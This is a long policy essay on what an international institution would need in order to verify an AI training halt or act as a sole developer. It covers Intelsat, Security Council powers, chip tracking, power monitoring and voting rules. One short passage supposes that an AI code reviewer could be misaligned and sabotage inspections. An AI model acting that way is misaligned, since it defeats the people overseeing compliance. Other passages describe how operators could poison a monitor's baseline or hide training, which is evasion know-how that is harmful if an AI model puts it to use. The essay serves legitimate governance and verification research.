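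The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat in August 1964. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return they got a share of the profits and free access to the inventions. COMSAT managed the system and hired competing contractors to do the engineering. The United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes and could never fall below half, though it needed some allied support for 14 kinds of important decision. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

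The Europeans accepted American control partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. They expected their own technology to improve and strengthen their bargaining position. Talks on permanent terms began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over a transition that lasted until 1979. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

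The United States had expected to lose influence. It cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay over one point on the equator and work with cheap, simple ground stations. AT&T had been developing satellites in lower orbits, which needed much more expensive ground stations. The United States determined which technology the world would use by leading the project at the start.

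Forethought thinks Intelsat is a closer model for AGI than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, although it will also matter strategically. The United States had a large technological lead but shared Intelsat because it expected to gain more that way than by acting alone. The negotiations took only two years, partly because the Americans kept them away from the UN, where they feared the Soviet Union would cause delays. America's allies would have more to offer an AGI project than they had to offer Intelsat, since the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its chips. Forethought concedes that AGI would have far more important military uses than communications satellites, and that private companies own nearly all the chips. It also leaves open whether an international AGI project would be desirable.

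The history is good evidence that the United States might agree to lead such a project on terms its allies could accept, but it gives less reason to expect that the project could keep everyone else out. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, partly because the United States was the only Western country that could launch such satellites. When France and West Germany asked the United States to launch their Symphonie satellites in the early 1970s, it agreed only on condition that they not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments responded by building their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Intelsat was competing with regional satellite systems by the 1980s.

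The Soviet Union also launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. It remained small, and Intelsat could safely ignore it because a second satellite network did not harm Intelsat's customers. An AGI project could not safely ignore a rival in the same way. If its members withheld chips from outsiders, as the United States had withheld rockets, the outsiders would probably try to make their own, and the monopoly would last only until they succeeded.

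### What the Security Council can order

The UN Security Council has much stronger legal powers than CERN or Intelsat. Under the 1945 UN Charter, every member state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII lets the Council declare a threat to the peace and then order countries to cut trade, transport or communications with the offender. If those measures are inadequate, it can authorise military force. Its orders override a country's other treaties, and a government cannot escape them by claiming the matter is domestic.

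The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa to be one. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could use the same power to ban AI training runs above a certain size worldwide, without a treaty. It could also appoint inspectors with the right to go anywhere, as it did in Iraq in 1991.

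But any permanent member can stop the Council from doing any of this. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes majority voting as the rule in most of the UN, with the permanent members' veto as the exception. A Security Council decision needs nine of 15 votes, and none of the five permanent members may vote against it, though they may abstain. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore veto any penalty for its own illegal AI project. Removing the veto would require amending the Charter, which needs the consent of all five.

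Permanent members also use their vetoes to protect friendly governments. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed within weeks. If an AI inspectorate needed the Council's approval every year, a permanent member could end it in the same way.

The drafters of an AI resolution could avoid that problem by giving it no expiry date. The Council would then have to pass another resolution to end the halt, and any permanent member could veto the new resolution. The United States and Britain used this power to keep sanctions on Iraq in place in the 1990s, when other members wanted to lift them. A halt adopted this way would be harder to leave than a treaty, because the Charter has no withdrawal clause. The United States and China might be reluctant to vote for it, since each would be giving the other a veto over ending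 it.

The Council also depends on states to carry out its orders. The Charter calls for member states to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever has. The Council instead authorised willing governments to use force over Kuwait in 1990 and Libya in 2011. The Council has no technical staff able to judge what a data centre is doing, so it would have to rely on an agency such as the IAEA or on its members' intelligence services.

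### The UN's AI bodies

The UN has given few resources to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly resolution that created them asked the Secretary-General to find staff to support them within existing resources, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year developing AI.

The panel's members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, which it presented in Geneva that July. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can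 handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.

The report also warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Yet the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought making them would politicise the panel's evidence. They are probably right, since governments would fight much harder over who sat on the panel if it recommended policies. But the warning is useful only if some other body has the power to act early, and the UN has given that power only to the Security Council.

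Governments first met for the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, academics and campaign groups. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, and so far has no mandate to continue after that. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Only governments could strengthen the Dialogue, and most of them seem to want it mainly for help in catching up.

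The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched another body in the same month, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. An institution would need the cooperation of these people, among others, to control AI chips and training runs. However, the commission's main concern is the 2.2 billion people who still have no internet access.

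### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

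China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it, that WAICO had 38 founding members and that preparations to establish the organisation were continuing (Yicai, *Foreign Ministry: China First to Ratify ...*, 2026, in Chinese). WAICO therefore had a treaty and a headquarters city but was not yet operating.

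The WAICO agreement provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council may also set up working groups and admit observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The organisation's official aims are to promote international cooperation on AI and steer its development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, suggests that if WAICO went on to produce binding rules, they could take the form of principles and guidelines, without a new treaty, and the UN would find it hard to leave WAICO out of its own discussions.

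WAICO could adopt binding rules, but China's foreign ministry says the organization will focus on practical cooperation and on helping developing countries build up their AI. WAICO would also struggle to enforce rules on advanced AI, because neither the United States nor the countries that make the best chips are members. Several of these chipmaking countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the summer of 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the Netherlands, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles. Pax Silica's declaration isn't binding, but its members could do far more than WAICO's to cut off a violator's supply of chips.

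### How the bodies measure up

| Body | Legal authority | Technical capacity | Enforcement reach | Decision procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | Inspection rights that each state has accepted | Strong, in nuclear measurement | Can withhold aid and suspend membership rights; otherwise depends on states | Majority of a 35-state board can find a violation |
| CERN | Over its own laboratories only | Very strong, in physics | Can expel members; none over outsiders | One vote per member state |
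| Intelsat, before privatisation | Limits on members' rival networks, looser from 1973 | Strong, through contractors | Little of its own; American control of rockets helped | Votes in proportion to use; the US had a majority until 1973 |
| UN Security Council | Binding on every UN member | None of its own | Sanctions and force, carried out by states | Nine votes of 15; any permanent member can veto |
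| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None | Scientific assessment | None | Reports and discussion; no binding decisions |
| WAICO | Possible, but untested | None yet | None yet | A Council of member states |

No worldwide body has both the skill to build or supervise advanced technology and the power to coerce a state that refuses to cooperate. The IAEA and the UN Special Commission came close in Iraq after 1991, but their authority there covered only one defeated country.

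The European Union has come closest to a permanent combination. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear industries, and the European Commission sends its own inspectors to check it. The Commission can place a company that breaks the rules under outside management, as it did with a German nuclear fuel manufacturer in 1990. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission comparable powers over AI companies. It can evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, restrict sales of them in Europe and fine the developers. These powers work because EU members already share courts and a market. They do not cover military material or military AI, and they could not stop a training run outside the EU, for example in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

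The International Seabed Authority is the closest thing in existing law to a sole developer. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, nobody may mine the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction without the Authority's permission. The convention also provides for the Authority to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which has never mined anything. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in the same areas. The Authority objected but had no means of stopping him.

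## What expertise and computing power would the institution need?

A verifier would need several thousand inspectors, a few hundred specialists who understand frontier AI as well as the people they are checking, and a fairly small data centre of its own. A sole developer would need one of the largest computing clusters in the world and protection against governments' best spies. Either would be a bigger technical undertaking than the IAEA, but only the sole developer would be expensive by the AI industry's standards.

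### The limits a verifier would police

In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors have to find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones, check what the chips are doing and detect forbidden research. Besides the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, three limits determine how much work that is:

- A cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.
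- A training run above 10^22 FLOP, which needs approval in advance, may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the agreement more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

The 10^24 FLOP limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took three times as much computation to train. Other plans set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which set limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

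The choice of limit affects what expertise the verifier needs. Ten thousand H100 chips would take about six years to perform 10^27 operations, but little more than two days to perform 10^24. An agency enforcing the higher limit could therefore, for now, concentrate on very large data centres.

### Finding the chips and keeping track of them

Most AI chips are easy to trace to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to known firms too, but about a million remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch has mapped facilities holding only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

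Inspectors could search for the others partly by satellite. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which are rare on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

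These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They rely on public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Finding the smaller sites would mean following sales records, interviewing the technicians who install cooling equipment, and watching the black market, through which smugglers have probably taken at least 100,000 H100s into China. This work is slow and calls for accountants and customs officers more than AI researchers. The agreement's 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters, since its drafters' timetable allows two years for those between 16 and 100 chips.

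New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. A Taiwanese company dominates fabrication, a Dutch company dominates lithography, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, get 14 days' notice before it moved again, and count it as working until they had certified its destruction.

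A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two, and using several servers can narrow down the location. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a rudimentary version already works on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, passed a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously in March 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, the system can't locate a chip whose owner refuses to install the software.

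### Telling training from ordinary use

Most of the permitted computing under a halt would be inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. Inspectors would have to distinguish it from training, preferably without reading the owner's data.

One way to verify a declared AI workload is to measure the chip's electric current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the pattern of permitted work from recordings of the chip idling and running a model, then flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 sessions of training hidden in bursts among ordinary work, with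 a median delay of three seconds.

This is an impressive result, but the test was far from real data centre conditions. The model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before reacting.

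The owner could also corrupt the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector trained only to read the monitor's output would have reported full compliance. The agency would need staff who could anticipate such tampering.

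*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's cables instead, using a device that records a digital fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a trusted computer repeat the work. Checking just 3,200 random samples would give them a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. The device exists only as a specification, though its designers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It wouldn't prevent secret training inside the data centre, but it would make it hard to get the results out.

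Repeating the work requires computers that both sides trust. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that uses a mutually verified data centre, and concludes that with a serious effort, governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years. The verifier wouldn't need an enormous number of machines. Rerunning a thousandth of the work done on the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would take about 20,000 similar chips, which would cost roughly $600 million at the 2025 price of an H100.

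Checks built into the chips would need fewer people on site, but they are further off, and inspectors would have to stay in the building until the checks are in place. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that physical inspection is ready now, while the methods a treaty would most need still require research. These include meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of what an owner has trained, and remote off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began in 2027, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2035. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could instead retrofit existing chips in a year or two.

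A cruder method, using slow cables between chips, might be available sooner. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so slow cables could block training but still allow inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this promising but warns of numerous drawbacks. One is that training methods are changing. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips scattered across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

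### Why sixteen chips could become too many

Suppose someone trains a model on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring. The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from any of the published plans.

An H100 performs about 5×10^14 useful operations per second during training, roughly half its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them perform 8×10^15 per second, so they would need 1.25×10^8 seconds, or about four years, to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Few people would wait four years for a model that was already behind the frontier when they started.

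But training methods may keep improving threefold a year, the rate that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 and that MIRI uses. After three years at that rate, a run would need only a twenty-seventh of the computation to reach the same capability, and the 16 chips would finish in 54 days. To restore the original four years, the agency would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to less than one. After a little over four years, the same capability would take only 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would have to report the run.

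| H100 chips | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time for the same capability three years later | What the site looks like from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4 years | 54 days | Two servers in a room |
| 100 | 7½ months | 9 days | A container with air conditioners |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 21 hours | An ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 2 hours | A data centre, usually visible to satellites |

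Progress might be slower than this during a halt, since fewer people would be working on it, but it might also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another advance of that size could remove two years of a treaty's safety margin in the week it was discovered.

The four years would shrink as training methods improved, so restricting research is hard to avoid in any halt meant to last a decade, even though it is the most intrusive part of Scher and colleagues' plan. A government that objected to policing research could still support a short halt, or one with limits that tightened every year, but inspectors enforcing the tightening limits would soon have to look for single chips.

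### Detecting forbidden research

Much AI research needs little equipment. Peter Barnett of MIRI studied the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

However, ideas that work on eight chips often fail on eight thousand, and some of the most valuable innovations show their full benefit only at large scale. A secret laboratory would eventually want a big cluster, and inspectors would be watching most of those. Scher therefore favours checking the training code at declared sites. If a run there used an important method that nobody had published before the halt, someone would probably have been doing forbidden research.

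The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. If each interview took two inspectors one day, interviewing all 5,000 people once a year would require about 45 full-time staff. The wider group worth watching may number in the tens of thousands. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would monitor the whereabouts of former researchers as well as their jobs, which would seriously intrude on the lives of people who had broken no law.

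AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that auditors inside the laboratories could spot banned work quite easily, because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments. This is probably right about a company that cooperates, but a government planning to cheat would run its project at a site without auditors. As AI systems take over more of the research, that project would also need fewer people who might reveal it, which is partly why Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

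Reviewing code would be the agency's most difficult job. Reviewers would have to recognise an important new training method in somebody else's program, perhaps under a misleading name, without holding up legitimate work on medicine or robotics. Few people outside the frontier companies could do this, and anyone who could would also know enough to help a forbidden project. Because the reviewers would see the code for every monitored run, their office would be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal AI secrets.

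Scher suggests that an AI system could screen all the code at high-risk organisations and tell human inspectors only whether it had found a violation. This would protect trade secrets and cover far more code than people could. But the code's owner might manipulate the AI reviewer or show it the wrong code, and the reviewer might itself be misaligned and sabotage the inspection.

An AI that can recognise a breakthrough in AI research can probably also help make one, and Scher would like to stop chips from running such models at all. The agency might end up guarding a model that it forbids everyone else to use. A weaker model could still sort the routine cases and leave the doubtful ones to people.

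### Staffing and paying for a verifier

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular annual budget of a little over €400 million (roughly $500 million), well over a third of which goes to nuclear verification. The agency relies on equipment, including about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, to cover more than 700 declared facilities, so most sites need only occasional visits.

An AI verifier would need more people, at least until better equipment was ready. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so keeping one American and one Chinese inspector at every site would take between 3,000 and 13,000. That range could be too high because many of those data centres hold few AI chips, or too low because the count is old and probably missed some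 in China. At $200,000 a person, the upper figure would cost about $2.7 billion a year.

That is more than five times the IAEA's budget but very little compared with what the industry it would oversee spends. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, or roughly the IAEA's annual budget every 11 hours. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to invest as much as $740 billion that year. A levy of 1 per cent on their investment would pay for the inspectors, the trusted data centre and a good deal of research.

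Hiring the specialists would be harder than finding the money. International civil servants' salaries are tied to those of a well-paid national civil service. Leading AI researchers often earn more than $1 million a year, and in 2025 Meta offered a few of them packages worth over $100 million. Paying 300 specialists $2 million each would cost $600 million. The levy could easily cover that, but it is more than the IAEA's whole regular budget. Member states would have to accept code reviewers earning several times as much as the agency's director-general.

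How hard it would be to hire experts depends on the treaty. If companies could continue frontier work under licence, they would keep outbidding the agency for researchers. A complete halt would put thousands of those researchers out of work. The agency would need their skills, and hiring them would make them less likely to join a secret project. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

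Governments could also lend staff, as they do to the IAEA. This would be the quickest way to get people with security clearances and intelligence experience, though their loyalties would be divided. Loans are less suitable for the code reviewers, who would need to stay long enough to learn how each company works. The IAEA already has this problem with its own employees, because it normally limits professional staff to seven years.

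### What a sole developer would have to assemble

Intelsat for AGI would have to train its own models with well over 10^27 FLOP to stay ahead of members training at that limit. A run of 10^27 operations would take nearly eight months on 100,000 H100s, or 23 days on a million. In nearly eight months, a million H100s could complete a run ten times larger.

At 2025 prices, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, excluding buildings and power supplies. They would draw around a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Newer chips would do the same work with less electricity, but companies would use them too.

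CERN, by comparison, has a budget of around 1.3 billion Swiss francs (about $1.6 billion), employs about 2,700 staff, and draws about 200 megawatts when its accelerators run at full power. The chips alone would cost $31 billion, or nearly 20 years of that budget. But that is less than the four companies invested in an average month of 2025, and a group of rich countries could pay it if their leaders thought the matter urgent.

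Building the project jointly might be harder than paying for it. The United States, China and the other members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, agreed in 2006 to contribute most of the parts themselves so that each country's industry would learn from the work. The parts arrived late, some did not fit, and the project is now many years behind schedule. An AGI project that divided its contracts this way could fall behind the companies it was meant to replace. Intelsat avoided this problem in its early years by buying from whoever offered the best satellites.

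The institution could have a smaller technical staff than CERN. OpenAI credited 470 people when it announced GPT-5, and Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135. But these people have worked together for years on software that belongs to their employers, and a new organisation could not acquire that shared experience or software by hiring individuals.

Contracting the work to existing companies, as MacAskill proposes, is the only approach likely to produce a frontier project within a year or two, because they already have the chips, code and teams. But the companies would then understand the AI better than the institution meant to control it.

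The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner, and its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. To avoid depending on its contractor in this way, an AGI institution would need enough researchers of its own to read the contractor's results, repeat the important safety tests and know when to stop a run. It would have to match the contractor's pay, or its best researchers would leave to work for the contractor.

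### Protecting the model from states

If the institution were the sole developer, it would hold the AI itself rather than secrets about other people's AI, as a verifier would. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte. Someone could copy it out of a data centre in 80 seconds over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is a common size.

Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends writing guidelines for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and testing those guidelines in a government facility. This suggests that no proven design exists yet, so a joint project would probably have to develop its own defences while it developed AGI. It could limit how fast data leaves the building, keep the weights encrypted except during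 use, and make researchers work on machines that could not copy the weights. Each measure would slow the research. Several would also have to work in more than one country if, as MacAskill proposes, half of the computing power were outside the United States.

No technical barrier protects against everyone with legitimate access. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to build nuclear weapons. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A joint AGI project would have many more contractors than Urenco did, and staff whose governments might one day want their own copy of the AI. The project could vet them all to the standard of a nuclear weapons laboratory, but the United States would probably then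 reject many of the foreign researchers who were supposed to reassure other countries.

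## How would the institution make decisions, and how quickly?

An institution that secured the exit would have to change its limits as AI changed, decide whether a state had broken them, authorise a response, approve or refuse dangerous training runs, and eventually declare the danger over. Its members would often disagree, so what happens in a deadlock matters as much as the number of votes needed to win. Delaying a training run until members agree on it is safe, but delaying the inspection of a suspicious building is dangerous.

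Forethought's survey of voting rules uses an idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes that requiring more votes slows decisions but makes it harder for a majority to exploit the states it outvotes. Countries therefore join organisations with unanimous voting quite readily, but then struggle to act through them. Even so, security organisations are more likely than others to choose unanimity.

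### What existing voting rules protect

Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors each year gives seats on the next board to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading country in any of eight regions that the ten leave out. The full membership elects another 22, mostly by regional quota. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting settles most questions, including non-compliance, so no leading nuclear state can block a finding alone. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, which gives the main contributors some protection.

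An AI agency could reserve seats in the same way for the countries that train frontier models or make AI chips. The ISIA treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies instead reserves them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. France would always have a seat, but the Netherlands would have to win an election, even though every advanced chip factory needs Dutch machines.

A poor choice of board seats could last for decades. IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board from 35 to 43 seats, but the change takes effect only once two-thirds of all members accept it. The IAEA was still urging governments to do so in 2024, and the number of acceptances required rises as more countries join.

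CERN's rules mainly protect its members' money. Each state has one vote, and a simple majority is usually enough. A new research programme needs approval from two-thirds of all members, including two-thirds of those taking part in it. Countries choose which programmes to join, pay only for those, and generally have no vote on the rest, so a majority can't make a small country pay for an extra accelerator it doesn't want. Letting members opt out works at CERN because an experiment in Geneva does no harm to those that stay out of it, but nobody can opt out of the consequences of a dangerous training run.

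Intelsat's interim rules protected American control while giving allies some power to delay. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, a share that Forethought traces to estimates of telephone traffic. The estimates counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent, so at least one European government had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay a launch but couldn't stop it if those three sided with Washington. Members ended up taking most decisions unanimously.

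An AI institution could copy the falling requirement, which lets a minority keep its vote but limits how long it can delay a decision. Sixty days would be too long for most of the institution's decisions, but six days might work.

Weaker states have often had another protection, the right to leave. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes how Western powers gave themselves heavier votes in the International Monetary Fund and offered weaker countries an exit clause in return. An adviser to the US State Department reasoned that the possibility of withdrawal would discourage large countries from abusing their votes. An AI institution can't offer this so freely, because a country that leaves may start training AI models. If it had weighted votes, its weaker members would need some other protection.

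### Two governments, each able to block

The table shows who would have to agree to each decision under the three plans with a voting rule. The entries for Intelsat for AGI follow the main proposal, not the treaty text in the appendix.

| Decision | ISIA treaty | US-China coalition | Intelsat for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the training limit | Majority of council members voting | Both governments | The United States alone |
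| Find a violation | Majority of the council | Both governments | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
| Authorise a joint response | Majority of the council | Both governments | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
| Approve a large training run | Agency staff; 30 days' silence counts as approval | Inspectors from both countries | The United States alone |
| Declare the danger over | Majority can raise the limits; repeal needs every party | Both governments | No such decision; permanent rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

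In the council that Scher and colleagues propose, neither the American nor the Chinese government can outvote the other, and neither would be likely to join on other terms. The council also handles training runs well, because a run doesn't start if the American and Chinese inspectors disagree about it. Under the ISIA treaty, by contrast, an overworked office could approve a dangerous run by missing a deadline.

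The same rule gives the wrong result for violations, because the accused government can block a finding by withholding its consent. The council could admit more members, but under the consensus rule each would also have a veto.

Neither government alone could raise the training limit or permanently lower it. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a fixed limit will permit more capable models every year. A government that wanted a weaker halt could therefore get one without proposing it, by refusing every request to lower the limit.

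### Who could outvote the United States in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan would divide the equity, and with it the votes, among the United States (52 per cent), the other eight founders (15 per cent), countries in good standing (10 per cent) and later buyers (23 per cent). The draft treaty leaves partly open who can vote, which affects how much the two-thirds rule for major decisions restrains the United States. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. Countries in good standing get equity, which should carry votes, but some of them won't be members, and the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The draft also doesn't specify whether the rule requires two-thirds of all equity or only of equity that carries a vote. The table assumes that only voting equity counts.

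| Who votes | Voting equity | US share of votes | All nine founders' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every shareholder, with countries holding the final 23 per cent | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| As above, but countries in good standing have no vote | 90 | 58% | 74% |
| Founders and countries in good standing, with companies holding the 23 per cent | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | 100% |

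If every share votes, the founders together hold a third of a percentage point more than two-thirds of the votes. If one founder with an average holding, just under 2 per cent, dissented, the others would need an outsider's support to reach two-thirds. The United States holds two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever at least 22 per cent of the equity carries no vote, as would be the case if companies held the 23 per cent.

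The organisation would probably start out that way, because it would sell the 23 per cent in stages. Until other countries bought shares, the United States would have at least 67.5 per cent of the votes. The first major decisions would probably include which company builds the AI and what constraints to put on its values. Like Intelsat's early choice of satellite, these decisions could outlast American control.

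Only the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree would then restrain the United States, but the draft treaty omits that condition. With it, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and any one of the rest would be enough. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block a decision only if all four refused.

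Requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carried a vote, would also restrain the United States, which would always need nearly 15 points from others. But if companies held the full 23 per cent, any group with 10.4 points could block a major decision, including one to enforce the rules.

The list of major decisions omits some of the most dangerous choices. It includes deploying a model, but not starting or continuing a training run, and apparently not changing the 10^27 FLOP limit. A "responsible scaling policy", which sets in advance the safety measures to take as the AI becomes more capable, would need two-thirds of the votes. If that policy were vague, the United States could decide alone whether to keep training during an intelligence explosion.

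Forethought limits allied influence to a few decisions to make the project easier to agree on and less bureaucratic. That is sensible for hiring and procurement, but much harder to defend for a training run that could endanger every member. Adding such runs to the list would slow the project only slightly if allies had a say only in whether to continue a run past an agreed warning sign.

### How fast the written procedures are

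Under the ISIA treaty's deadlines, a complaint could lead to an inspection in about a week. That would be fast enough against a violator with 100,000 H100 chips, who would need nearly eight months for a run of 10^27 operations. With a million chips, the run would take 23 days, which leaves about two weeks for the finding, the response and any effect it might have.

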